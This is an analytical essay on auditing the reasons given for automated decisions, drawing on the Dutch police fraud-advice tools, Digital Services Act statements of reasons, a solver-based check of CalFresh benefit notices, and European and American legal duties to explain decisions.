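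In Toulmin's terms, each of these gives a claim and a fact. The second also tells the person what to do next, and hints at a rule by implying a waiting period. The first omits both the rule that a listed shop counts as safe and anything that would override the listing. The omission is a little surprising, because the Dutch police already use several applications based on computational argumentation (Borg and Bex, 2021, *Explaining Arguments at the Dutch National Police*).

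A wronged person would need the missing exception most. The full text might read: "We advise against a report because our system lists this shop as trustworthy. The listing does not apply if the site you used was a copy of the real one." A victim of a copied site would know that the advice was wrong in her case, while most other readers would still have a good reason to follow it. Including the exception might reduce mistaken reports without discouraging justified ones, but none of these experiments compared such a text with the shorter one.

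## What justification records from working systems show

The Dutch police tool that advises people whether to report online fraud has been running since September 2019, and people have used it more than 300,000 times. Systems like this produce records of decisions made in real use. An auditor can use these records to learn what reasons people receive, but only in the cases the records cover.

### Advice from the Dutch police

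When the tool launched, the trade magazine Security Management reported that the national fraud desk received 42,000 reports a year and that staff found no crime in about 10,000 of them. In one case, dozens of people reported a shop that had sold air conditioners during a heatwave and couldn't deliver them because its Chinese supplier had failed to deliver. That is a breach of contract, so the police can only refer the buyers to a legal advice desk.

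Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, explains how the tool sorts such cases:

1. Software searches the person's written account for facts, such as whether they paid, and the person corrects any mistakes.
2. The tool builds arguments for and against each possible piece of advice from these facts and 43 rules. The rules come from the fraud article of the Dutch Criminal Code and from police policy.
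3. It checks whether any answer the person could still give would change the conclusion. If so, it asks the most important remaining question and repeats this step.
4. Once no answer could change the conclusion, it gives its advice with a short explanation.

*The National Police Lab AI* (Bex, 2023) uses an invented case to show how a tool advises people on whether to report fraud. A buyer paid for a bicycle that never arrived. The seller had said he lived far away and would have to send it, but the buyer then saw on Facebook that he lived nearby. The tool extracts the payment, the missing delivery and the false location, which suggests deception. It still has to ask how long the buyer has waited and whether something went wrong with the delivery. If he has waited less than five days, the tool tells him that this is why the case isn't fraud and recommends that he not file a report yet.

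Odekerken and her colleagues worked out every minimal set of facts that settles the advice against reporting. There were few enough for someone to write an explanation for each by hand. The tool shows the first explanation that matches the case, so the facts it cites are always enough to produce the advice under the rules. This is a stronger guarantee of faithfulness than a language model's explanation provides.

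The explanation can still be incomplete, like the one in Arunkumar's housing example. If someone ordered two days ago from a shop that the police list as trustworthy, both facts count against a report. The tool shows the text for only one of them, and it may stop asking questions once one reason settles the matter.

The exceptions were the hardest rules to write. The police recently began to accept reports of attempted fraud, where the buyer noticed the trick before paying. A buyer who hasn't waited long enough has no case of completed fraud, but the police experts found it hard to say whether the waiting period should also block a report of an attempt. Odekerken's team settled such questions by showing the experts sample cases and asking what the advice should be. An auditor would need a record of those discussions, because the finished rules don't include the reasons for them.

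#### Judging web shops

A second tool helps police analysts decide whether a web shop is fraudulent. No law defines a fraudulent shop, so the tool compares each shop with ones analysts have already judged. If a shop's features are at least as bad as those of a shop they judged fraudulent, the tool classifies it as fraudulent too. It identifies honest shops in the same way, and leaves the case undecided if no earlier shop settles it.

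In Odekerken's sample output, a shop seems honest because its company registration and VAT numbers are valid, and the output lists a comparable earlier shop as a precedent. According to the output, the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst could check by making a payment. This justification is close to Toulmin's full layout, with the precedent in place of a rule and the foreign account as a possible objection.

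The analyst can also correct the facts. For example, the software may treat a trustmark on a site as fake after learning from the trustmark company that the shop isn't registered. If the analyst looks at the page and sees that the image isn't a trustmark, the argument fails and the classification may change.

These classifications also affect users of the first tool. The police take fraudulent shops offline and can add honest ones to the list of trusted shops that the advice tool consults. If an analyst wrongly approves a shop, its victims may be told that they bought from a trusted seller, without seeing the reasons for the listing. Because of risks like this, analysts have to check every classification, which takes time but protects people from the tool's mistakes. Bex reports that an informal evaluation found 90 per cent accuracy in identifying fraudulent shops, and quotes the remark "I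 have to check the website myself anyway".

(The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes two further police applications. One helps officers choose among more than 600 types of crime, and the other draws up their to-do lists.)

#### What the published figures cover

Analysts assess the fraud reports that people submit, typically without relying on the tool's advice, and they agree with it in about 85 per cent of cases. If 32,000 of 42,000 reports concern a crime, as in the figures from the launch, a tool that always recommended reporting would agree with the analysts about 76 per cent of the time, so 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The mix of cases has probably changed since then, partly because some people now drop their reports. Some disagreements arise only because the analyst has newer information, such as a later finding that the shop is fraudulent.

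More importantly, the figure covers only reports that people submitted. According to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, people can ignore the advice and the police process every report. Analysts can therefore find mistaken advice not to file only when the victim ignores it. Bex reports that in the survey experiments, 40 to 60 per cent of people filed against the advice when it came without an explanation, and 20 to 35 per cent did so when it came with one. If explanations have the same effect on real users, analysts will see fewer of the tool's mistakes, and the agreement rate may not change.

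The other published checks don't fill this gap. Users rated the tool 4.3 out of 5 on average, but they did so immediately after using it, when few could know whether the advice was right. According to the register, an independent study examined how easy the tool is to understand and use, and the police followed its recommendations on language and design. The register's field for an impact assessment is blank, with a note that the tool collects no new data.

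Outsiders also can't assume that published rules match the ones in use. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) illustrates the web shop tool with a rule that a retracted complaint no longer counts, unless the police know the shop's owner. But the paper uses an adjusted version of the system, partly because the police can't publish the real one. The secrecy is understandable, since fraudsters adapt to police procedures, but it means only people with inside access can check the system in detail.

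### Platforms' reasons for removing content

A much larger set of records comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give a statement of reasons when it restricts a post or an account. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts, any use of automation, the rule and why the content falls under it, and how the user can seek redress. Online platforms also send each statement, with personal data removed, to a public database, which listed 4.70 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to Brandes. Many of the decisions are automated, and TikTok labels 91 per cent of its statements as fully automated.

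*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) draws on all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. It compares them with the totals in the platforms' own transparency reports, which had just moved to a common format. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should match.

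| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |

The database counts for Facebook and Pinterest are fairly close to those in the platforms' own reports, but the database has less than 1 per cent of the actions that YouTube reported. Some gaps could come from platforms sorting the same actions differently. For example, Snapchat attributes 1.76 million actions in the database to outside notices of illegal content, but only 2,961 in its report. Mislabelling can't explain the whole difference, because even if Snapchat took all of those 1.76 million actions on its own initiative, the database would contain about 2.4 million such actions, an eighth of the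 number in its report.

The information on automation is also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't label a single statement as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its statements as non-automated, although it often acted almost instantly. X took a median of about 31 days to submit its statements, while LinkedIn usually submitted on the same day. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already found widespread inconsistency and attributed it partly to the database's design, which doesn't suit what platforms need to report.

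If the two sources don't match, at least one is wrong or they count different things. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't link a statement to the post it describes. They also can't read the post to check whether the rule applies.

Auditors also cannot use the database to make the comparison that exposed the benefits office, because platforms do not file a statement when they leave a similar post alone.

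### A false record that passes every check

Brandes asks a more basic question about records like these, which is how much anyone can establish by reading them. He separates four properties.

| Property | What it requires | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The required fields are present and filled in, and they don't contradict one another | Software |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough for a reader to explain the outcome, judge its limits, derive it again and challenge it | A reader |
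| Fidelity | The record gives a true account of the decision | Evidence from outside the record |
| Merits | The decision was right | A judgement about the rule, the evidence and how the rule was applied |

Fidelity is broader than faithfulness because it also covers whether the person named on the record made the decision and whether the recorded date is correct. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it has both adequacy and fidelity, so a sufficient record can document a wrong decision.

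In the first of two invented records, three annotators vote on whether an item in a data set should carry the label "medical device". They split two to one, and a reviewer settles the matter. Brandes then falsified the record by changing the dissenting vote to agreement and calling the result unanimous. The false version passed all four of his software checks and read like a good record. Only a comparison with another source, such as the annotation software's log, could expose it.

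The second record is truthful, but the decision is wrong. A rule flags changes to a clinical trial's registered outcomes if they happen after the trial has begun to enrol patients. The record gives a start date later than the change, yet the system flagged the change. This record also passed every check, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the stated dates will find the mistake, and the record includes where to object. This makes it far more useful to an auditor than a tidy but false record.

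People sometimes alter records, as some practitioners told Chappidi and colleagues. Brandes adds that most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records or sorted events into more favourable categories. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. These individual reports show that falsification happens, but not how common it is.

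#### Ten questions for a platform's statement

Brandes also turned his four uses of a record into ten questions and used them to assess the database. He first checked whether its format has room for each answer. He then examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform.

| Question | Does the format have room for the answer? | Statements that answer it fully, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | Partly | 7 |
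| Why was the matter unsettled? | No | 0 |
| What material was the decision based on? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it apply? | Yes | 25 |
| What does the outcome not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for the outcome to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can someone derive the decision again? | No | 0 |
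| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

The format fully answers four of the ten questions. The fifth row of the table is the most worrying, because the format has a field for explaining why the content falls under the rule, but platforms mostly don't use it for that. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text gave this reason. Of those 18, 15 restated the ground, described the process or named no rule, and the other three named a narrower rule without identifying what in the item broke it.

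In Toulmin's terms, a statement that names only the broken rule has a claim and perhaps a warrant, but it lacks the fact that connects them. A seller who learns only that a listing broke the rules on prohibited goods can't tell which detail to dispute. By contrast, one platform told a developer that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension didn't use, which the developer could check directly.

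Some fields had been filled in only because the form required them. One statement had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another, the team wrote that it didn't know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision so that the upload would work. A program that checks only for blank fields would accept both.

The lack of information on how to challenge a decision is easier to excuse, because the public database has no field for it. Article 17 requires platforms to give this information to the user, but Brandes didn't see the statements that users received, so his result doesn't show that platforms left it out of those.

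The sample has other limits. Brandes alone wrote the questions, the record format, the checks and the invented records. A language model graded the statements and he checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The result also depends on how strictly one reads the text. A photograph rejected for a "Photo Quality Issue" counts as having a reason under the main reading. Under a stricter reading, which requires a fact about the particular photograph, 24 of the 25 statements don't count as giving a reason.

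Twenty-three of the statements came from a single day, and a small marketplace counted as much as a platform that submits millions, so 18 in 25 is not an estimate of the share among all 4.70 billion statements. Even if the platforms had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with a share of anywhere from about half of platforms to 86 per cent. It is still good evidence that a required field doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

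### Checking food-benefit notices with a solver

Software can check a justification for more than blank fields if it has the governing rules in a form it can apply. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried this on CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. A county that refuses or ends someone's benefits must send a notice with the legal basis. The method checks the notice in the same way whether a program, a caseworker or both made the decision.

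They chose 50 disputed cases from the state's public register of hearing decisions, with ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The original case files weren't available, so they took the county's explanation from the hearing decision. The method has four steps:

1. A language model translates each provision of the CalFresh regulations into a logical rule, stored with its citation.
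2. Software extracts the facts, the county's explanation and the outcome from the hearing decision, and the language model translates the explanation into the same logical vocabulary.
3. A solver, the kind of program that VERDICT uses to match patients to trials, checks whether the rules, facts, explanation and outcome can all hold together.
4. If they can't, the solver finds a small set of rules that conflict, and the software reports their citations.

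One case concerned a man in San Diego County who lived alone. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The county ended his food benefits because the total was over the limit, which the researchers entered as $2,082. The solver found the notice consistent with the regulations. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and cited the income rule, which doesn't allow benefits for someone over the limit.

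They did the same with all 50 cases, which gave 50 original notices and 50 reversed ones.

| Type of case | Original notices accepted | Reversed notices rejected | Score for citing the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Residency | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Resources | 100% | 100% | 0.72 |

With ten cases of each type, these rates imply two errors in 100 trials. The solver rejected one original notice and accepted one reversed notice, both about student status.

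It was less precise about which rule was at fault. The last column is an F1 score, which falls when the system cites extra rules or misses expected ones. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the expected rule consistently appeared among those cited. If it always did, the score of 0.51 for income cases means that only about one in three cited rules was the expected one. A lawyer could easily look through three rules, but a claimant without legal help might struggle.

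#### What the test leaves out

The reversed notices are a very easy test, since a county is unlikely to tell someone that she qualifies because her income is too high. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that their method reveals violations even in explanations that look reasonable, but they created the violations in their test by reversing outcomes. The solver accepted 49 of the 50 original notices, so the study doesn't show how often California's notices are faulty. A harder test would use plausible mistakes, such as last year's income limit or an overlooked exemption for students.

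Wrongful refusals may be harder to catch than wrongful approvals. The published income rule makes anyone over the limit ineligible, but it doesn't make anyone under the limit eligible. Suppose the man's only income was his earnings of $728.11 and the county still ended his benefits for excess income. The refusal wouldn't contradict the rule, so the solver would flag it only if the software had also recorded, as a fact to check, the county's claim that he was over the limit. The paper describes recording such claims in general, but the formula it prints for this notice contains only the conditional rule. An agency that wants to use the method should test it on wrongful refusals first, because those are the decisions applicants appeal.

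The solver also didn't examine the point that the man disputed. He accepted the figures but testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefits wouldn't count, and without them his income was well under the limit. The judge settled the dispute by citing a separate regulation that counts unemployment benefits as income. The solver started with the total of $2,678.41, including the benefits, as a given fact.

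A notice can also pass even if it leaves out a reason. If the man had also owned too many assets, a notice that mentioned only his income would still have been consistent with the law. Finding such omissions requires a full list of reasons, like the one Arunkumar's programs calculated.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla caution that a failed justification doesn't prove the decision wrong. Suppose the county had ended the man's benefits on the grounds that he lived outside the county, although his file gave a San Diego address. The notice would fail, but his income would still make him ineligible. He could reasonably demand a proper notice, but he would probably still lose the benefits.

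The hearing register also records how each judge ruled, so researchers could run the solver on both upheld and overturned notices and compare how often the justifications fail. This would show whether failed justifications are a useful warning of wrong decisions, which researchers cannot tell from overturned notices alone.

### What an auditor can learn from records

An auditor can prove that a fault occurs from a single record, without a representative sample. For example, one statement with "VIDE" in the field for the facts shows that the database accepts that entry. Comparing two separately kept records of the same events can reveal more, as it did with the platforms' totals.

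An auditor estimating how often a fault occurs has to include people who did not complain. The Dutch police could randomly select people who followed the advice not to report and invite them to have an analyst review their cases. If analysts examined 300 such cases and found no victims of fraud, the police could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the people who follow the advice are victims. Auditors would need similar samples of Californians who never requested a hearing and of posts that platforms left up.

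Even a good sample of existing records wouldn't show whether structured reasons make decisions better or easier to challenge. The police tool differs from the old web form in its questions as well as its explanations, and the platforms' statements arrived with other new legal duties. To separate these effects, an organisation would need to run a randomised trial, as a bank could with its refusal letters.

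## What laws and courts require of the reasons given

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the facts behind a decision, the rule applied, how the rule applies to those facts and how to challenge the decision. Most laws on automated decisions require less, and they differ in what they leave out. For example, a borrower refused a loan in Vienna can demand an explanation of how the lender's software used her data, while one in Chicago may get only a short list of factors.

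### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. In October 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient.

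The little information CK did receive may also have been false, since it showed that she had very good credit although the actual profiling had led to the refusal. The Vienna court asked to enforce the 2019 decision therefore wanted to know whether she was entitled to information she could check. Its expert thought the company should disclose her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could test whether the company's account was true.

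The dispute concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this information must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. It reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision or give their own view of it, which they can't properly do unless they understand the reasons for it.

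The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A company can't just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person couldn't use either. This applies even if the system is complex. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the system used.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The bank in the loan example could write that its model used the applicant's income, job and defaults, that it would have approved her without the defaults, and that a slightly higher income would have made no difference. The bank would have to rerun the model with different data to find this out, because a list of factors breaks down the original score and doesn't predict what a new one would be. Such a letter would also avoid giving her a true reason that she couldn't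 act on to change the result. But it wouldn't tell her why the cut-off is 0.6, and the ruling doesn't require the bank to justify that figure, because her right is only to an explanation.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If a model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, reasons that a language model writes from the credit policy don't meet the standard, however sensible they are. Applying this to CK's case, the Court of Justice held that the company must explain how the actual profiling reached its result and why that result differed from the one it had given her.

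It did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores. She can check her own data under another part of Article 15. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. This case-by-case balancing was incompatible with an Austrian law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. In such cases the regulator or court is better placed than the applicant to test whether the explanation is true, which fits Brandes's point that nobody can establish fidelity from a record alone.

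### When a person has to be involved

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

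Much depends on whether a decision is "solely" automated. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines from European data protection authorities that human involvement must be "not a token review". The experiments with reviewers suggest that a high rate of agreement with the system isn't enough for an outsider to tell whether a loan officer's review is a token one.

Article 22 can also apply to a company that leaves the final step to someone else. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company can therefore owe an explanation for a lender's refusal.

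The largest penalty under this article so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that received the original complaint, Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human intervention. Those drivers could no longer earn money through the platform. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers.

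Uber disputes the findings. It says that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and a chance to object (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The company said in August it would appeal, so a court could still reduce or cancel the fine.

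The breach doesn't depend on whether the drivers were innocent. A driver who took long detours to inflate fares had the same right to a human decision as one the software misjudged. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often the software was wrong.

(Britain has moved the other way. Since February 2026, Rijo explains, it has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place, with a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records.)

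### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if a person made the decision. *Article 86*, published with its later amendments by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of its decision. The right applies only if the organisation relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

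Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The applicant in the loan example could therefore ask how the loan officer used the model's estimate. Huang and Grote think a person needs this information to contest a decision with a human in charge. But Article 86 doesn't mention the rule behind the decision, and it provides no appeal.

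It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay doesn't cover it directly. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates.

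The rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it is delayed until December 2027. A bank could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that the delay had a different purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities, and a bank needs neither to describe how it reached a decision.

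The applicant's reading seems slightly better, because the legislators left Article 86 off their list of what to delay, but the amended wording doesn't rule out the bank's reading. Publications also differ on the date. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written before the amendment, gives August 2026. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives August 2027, which doesn't match Article 113.

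### New rules for consumer credit

Borrowers may not need Article 86 much, because it applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives them more specific rights. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit must tell the borrower whether the assessment was automated and how to contest it.

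The word "involves" makes the directive's duty broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender can't avoid the duty by having an officer sign off each score, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the officer's review was token. But the directive excludes mortgages and most loans above 100,000 euros, and borrowers depend on the national laws that implement it.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

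American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires the lender to state the principal ones. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, so the law also requires faithfulness. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

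Under the commentary, a lender can choose reasons from a scorecard in two ways. It can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or those on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 90 and the applicant scored 68.

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
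|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Time at address | 8 | 30 | 10 |
| Income | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Employment | 30 | 25 | 20 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name her repayment history and time at address under the first method, with gaps of 25 and 22 points, and her repayment history and income under the second, with gaps of 20 and 10 points. Both answers accurately reflect the same scorecard, so an auditor who compares lenders' letters needs to know which method each lender used.

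Under Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. Its notice can say "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short, so she may learn which fact counted but not what rule the lender applied or how it connected that fact to the decision. Regulation B doesn't give her a right to appeal to the lender, but the notice names a federal agency that oversees the lender, and a separate law lets her dispute errors in her credit report.

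In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to narrow Regulation B, mainly by removing liability for policies that unintentionally harm a protected group. The proposal would not change the duty to give reasons, which the Bureau can't abolish by rewriting the regulation because it comes from the statute. But narrowing liability for unintended harm would weaken the legal basis for the comparison across applicants that exposed the benefits office's selective refusals.

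Colorado's legislature went further in a 2024 act on high-risk AI systems. As passed, it required organisations to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and how much the AI system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. It also required them to let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025 before these duties took effect, and the state's rules on automated decisions have been unsettled since. The original text therefore shows what legislators thought people needed, but it is a less reliable guide to what Coloradans can demand today. California's regulator has also adopted rules on automated decisions. According to Rijo, the duties in those rules apply from January 2027.

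### Reasons given at the time of the decision

American courts have a stricter rule for public agencies: they judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule is named after *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 case in which the Supreme Court reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission order that stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission had relied on earlier court decisions, which turned out not to support the order. Its lawyers then defended the order on other grounds, which the Court refused to consider.

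One reason for the rule is that the legislature gave the power to decide to the agency, not to its lawyers or the courts. An appeal court reviewing a trial court, by contrast, can uphold a correct result for a reason the trial judge never gave. Babic and colleagues modeled challenges to AI decisions on appeals from trial courts, but the rule for agencies would better protect an affected person against a convenient reason supplied after the decision.

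The Court applied the rule again in 2020, when it reviewed the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that deferred deportation for people brought to the country as children. The Court declined to consider the new reasons in a fuller memorandum that an official wrote nine months after the decision. It said the agency could either elaborate on its original reasons or make a new decision. The second option limits what a successful challenger gains, because the agency can reach the same result on new grounds. The Commission did this after losing in 1943, and the Court upheld its new decision in 1947.

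Suppose a benefits agency's model refuses a claim, the claimant sues, and the agency then has a language model write reasons from the file. The agency is in much the same position as the Commission's lawyers, and a court should ignore any grounds the agency didn't give when it refused the claim. The new reasons might be good, but they would belong in a new decision.

Requiring reasons at the time of the decision offers much less protection when a language model can write them seconds after another model has scored the claim, before the agency issues its decision. The reasons are then part of the official decision from the start, so they comply with *Chenery* even if they had no influence on the score. Courts also don't normally investigate what an official was thinking.

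Courts usually don't look behind an agency's stated reasons, but they make an exception if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, which was to help enforce voting rights. Records showed that the commerce secretary had decided to add the question first and looked for a reason afterwards, and the Court called the explanation contrived. Testing an agency's model on pairs of cases that differ in only one fact might provide similar evidence against the model, though a claimant would first need access to it.

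*Chenery* doesn't apply to private banks. The nearest equivalents for them are the European requirement that lenders explain what they "actually applied" and the American requirement that they name factors they actually considered.

### What each duty asks for

| Duty | Rule | Facts | Link between them | Route of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles applied | The personal data used | How the data led to the result | Human intervention and a right to contest, for decisions under a contract or by consent |
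| AI Act, Article 86 | Not mentioned | The main elements of the decision | The AI system's role | None |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The logic of the assessment | Not listed separately | The effect of the processing on the decision | Review by the lender |
| Regulation B | No | The principal factors | No | A federal agency's name, but no appeal to the lender |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as passed | No | Principal reasons, with the type and source of data | How the AI system contributed | Correction and appeal |
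| Review of American agencies | Yes | Yes | A rational connection between the facts and the choice | Court |

Only the last row comes close to Toulmin's layout. Its requirement of a rational connection, which comes from a 1983 Supreme Court case on car safety rules, resembles a warrant. None of the other duties expressly requires an organisation to state the exceptions to its rule or the objections it considered. A bank could comply with most of them without telling an applicant that an illness would have excused her defaults.

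### Whether arguments suit the law best

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that explanations built from arguments and counterarguments suit law better than the alternatives, because legal conclusions can be defeated by new facts, are open to dispute and depend on values. The alternatives they compare include examples and rules. A driver fined for running a red light could receive an earlier case with the same result, or learn what would have changed the outcome or what would have made no difference. Rules are more explicit because readers don't have to infer the principle from examples. One way to represent a precedent is with three rules: one that favours the claimant, one that favours the defendant, and one that settles which takes priority.

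This is a convincing description of how lawyers reason. It fits the tie between a payslip and a tax record, for example, where the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. But it doesn't show that the law requires explanations in this form. The Court of Justice was willing to accept one of the simpler alternatives, a statement of what change in CK's data would have changed the result. Argument-based reasons could still be the best way to exceed the legal minimum. Prajescu and Confalonieri themselves list testing in real judicial settings among the remaining work.

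They also expect explanations to help people accept adverse decisions. The experiments with affected people suggest they do, but acceptance is a poor measure of legal protection if some of those decisions are wrong.

### Whether the rights work in practice

An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because it is confined to high-risk systems and overshadowed by the similar right in the GDPR. The older right has problems too. CK won a final judgment in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her, all over a contract worth 10 euros a month. Few people would persist for that long. (Later cases may move faster. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.)

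A right to an explanation of one's own case also reveals little about how a system treats other people. Prajescu and Confalonieri cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's model was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. A family told that nationality was among the data used would have had a ground for complaint, but only a comparison across families could show how much nationality mattered. The Vienna expert's list of scores would have allowed a similar comparison, but under the ruling a court or regulator has to decide whether an applicant may see such data.

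Groups have had more success. A French human rights association filed the complaint against Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and Sterling reports that a Swiss organisation, PersonalData.io, helped drivers request data about the decisions. Even so, the events began in 2018, the association complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action.
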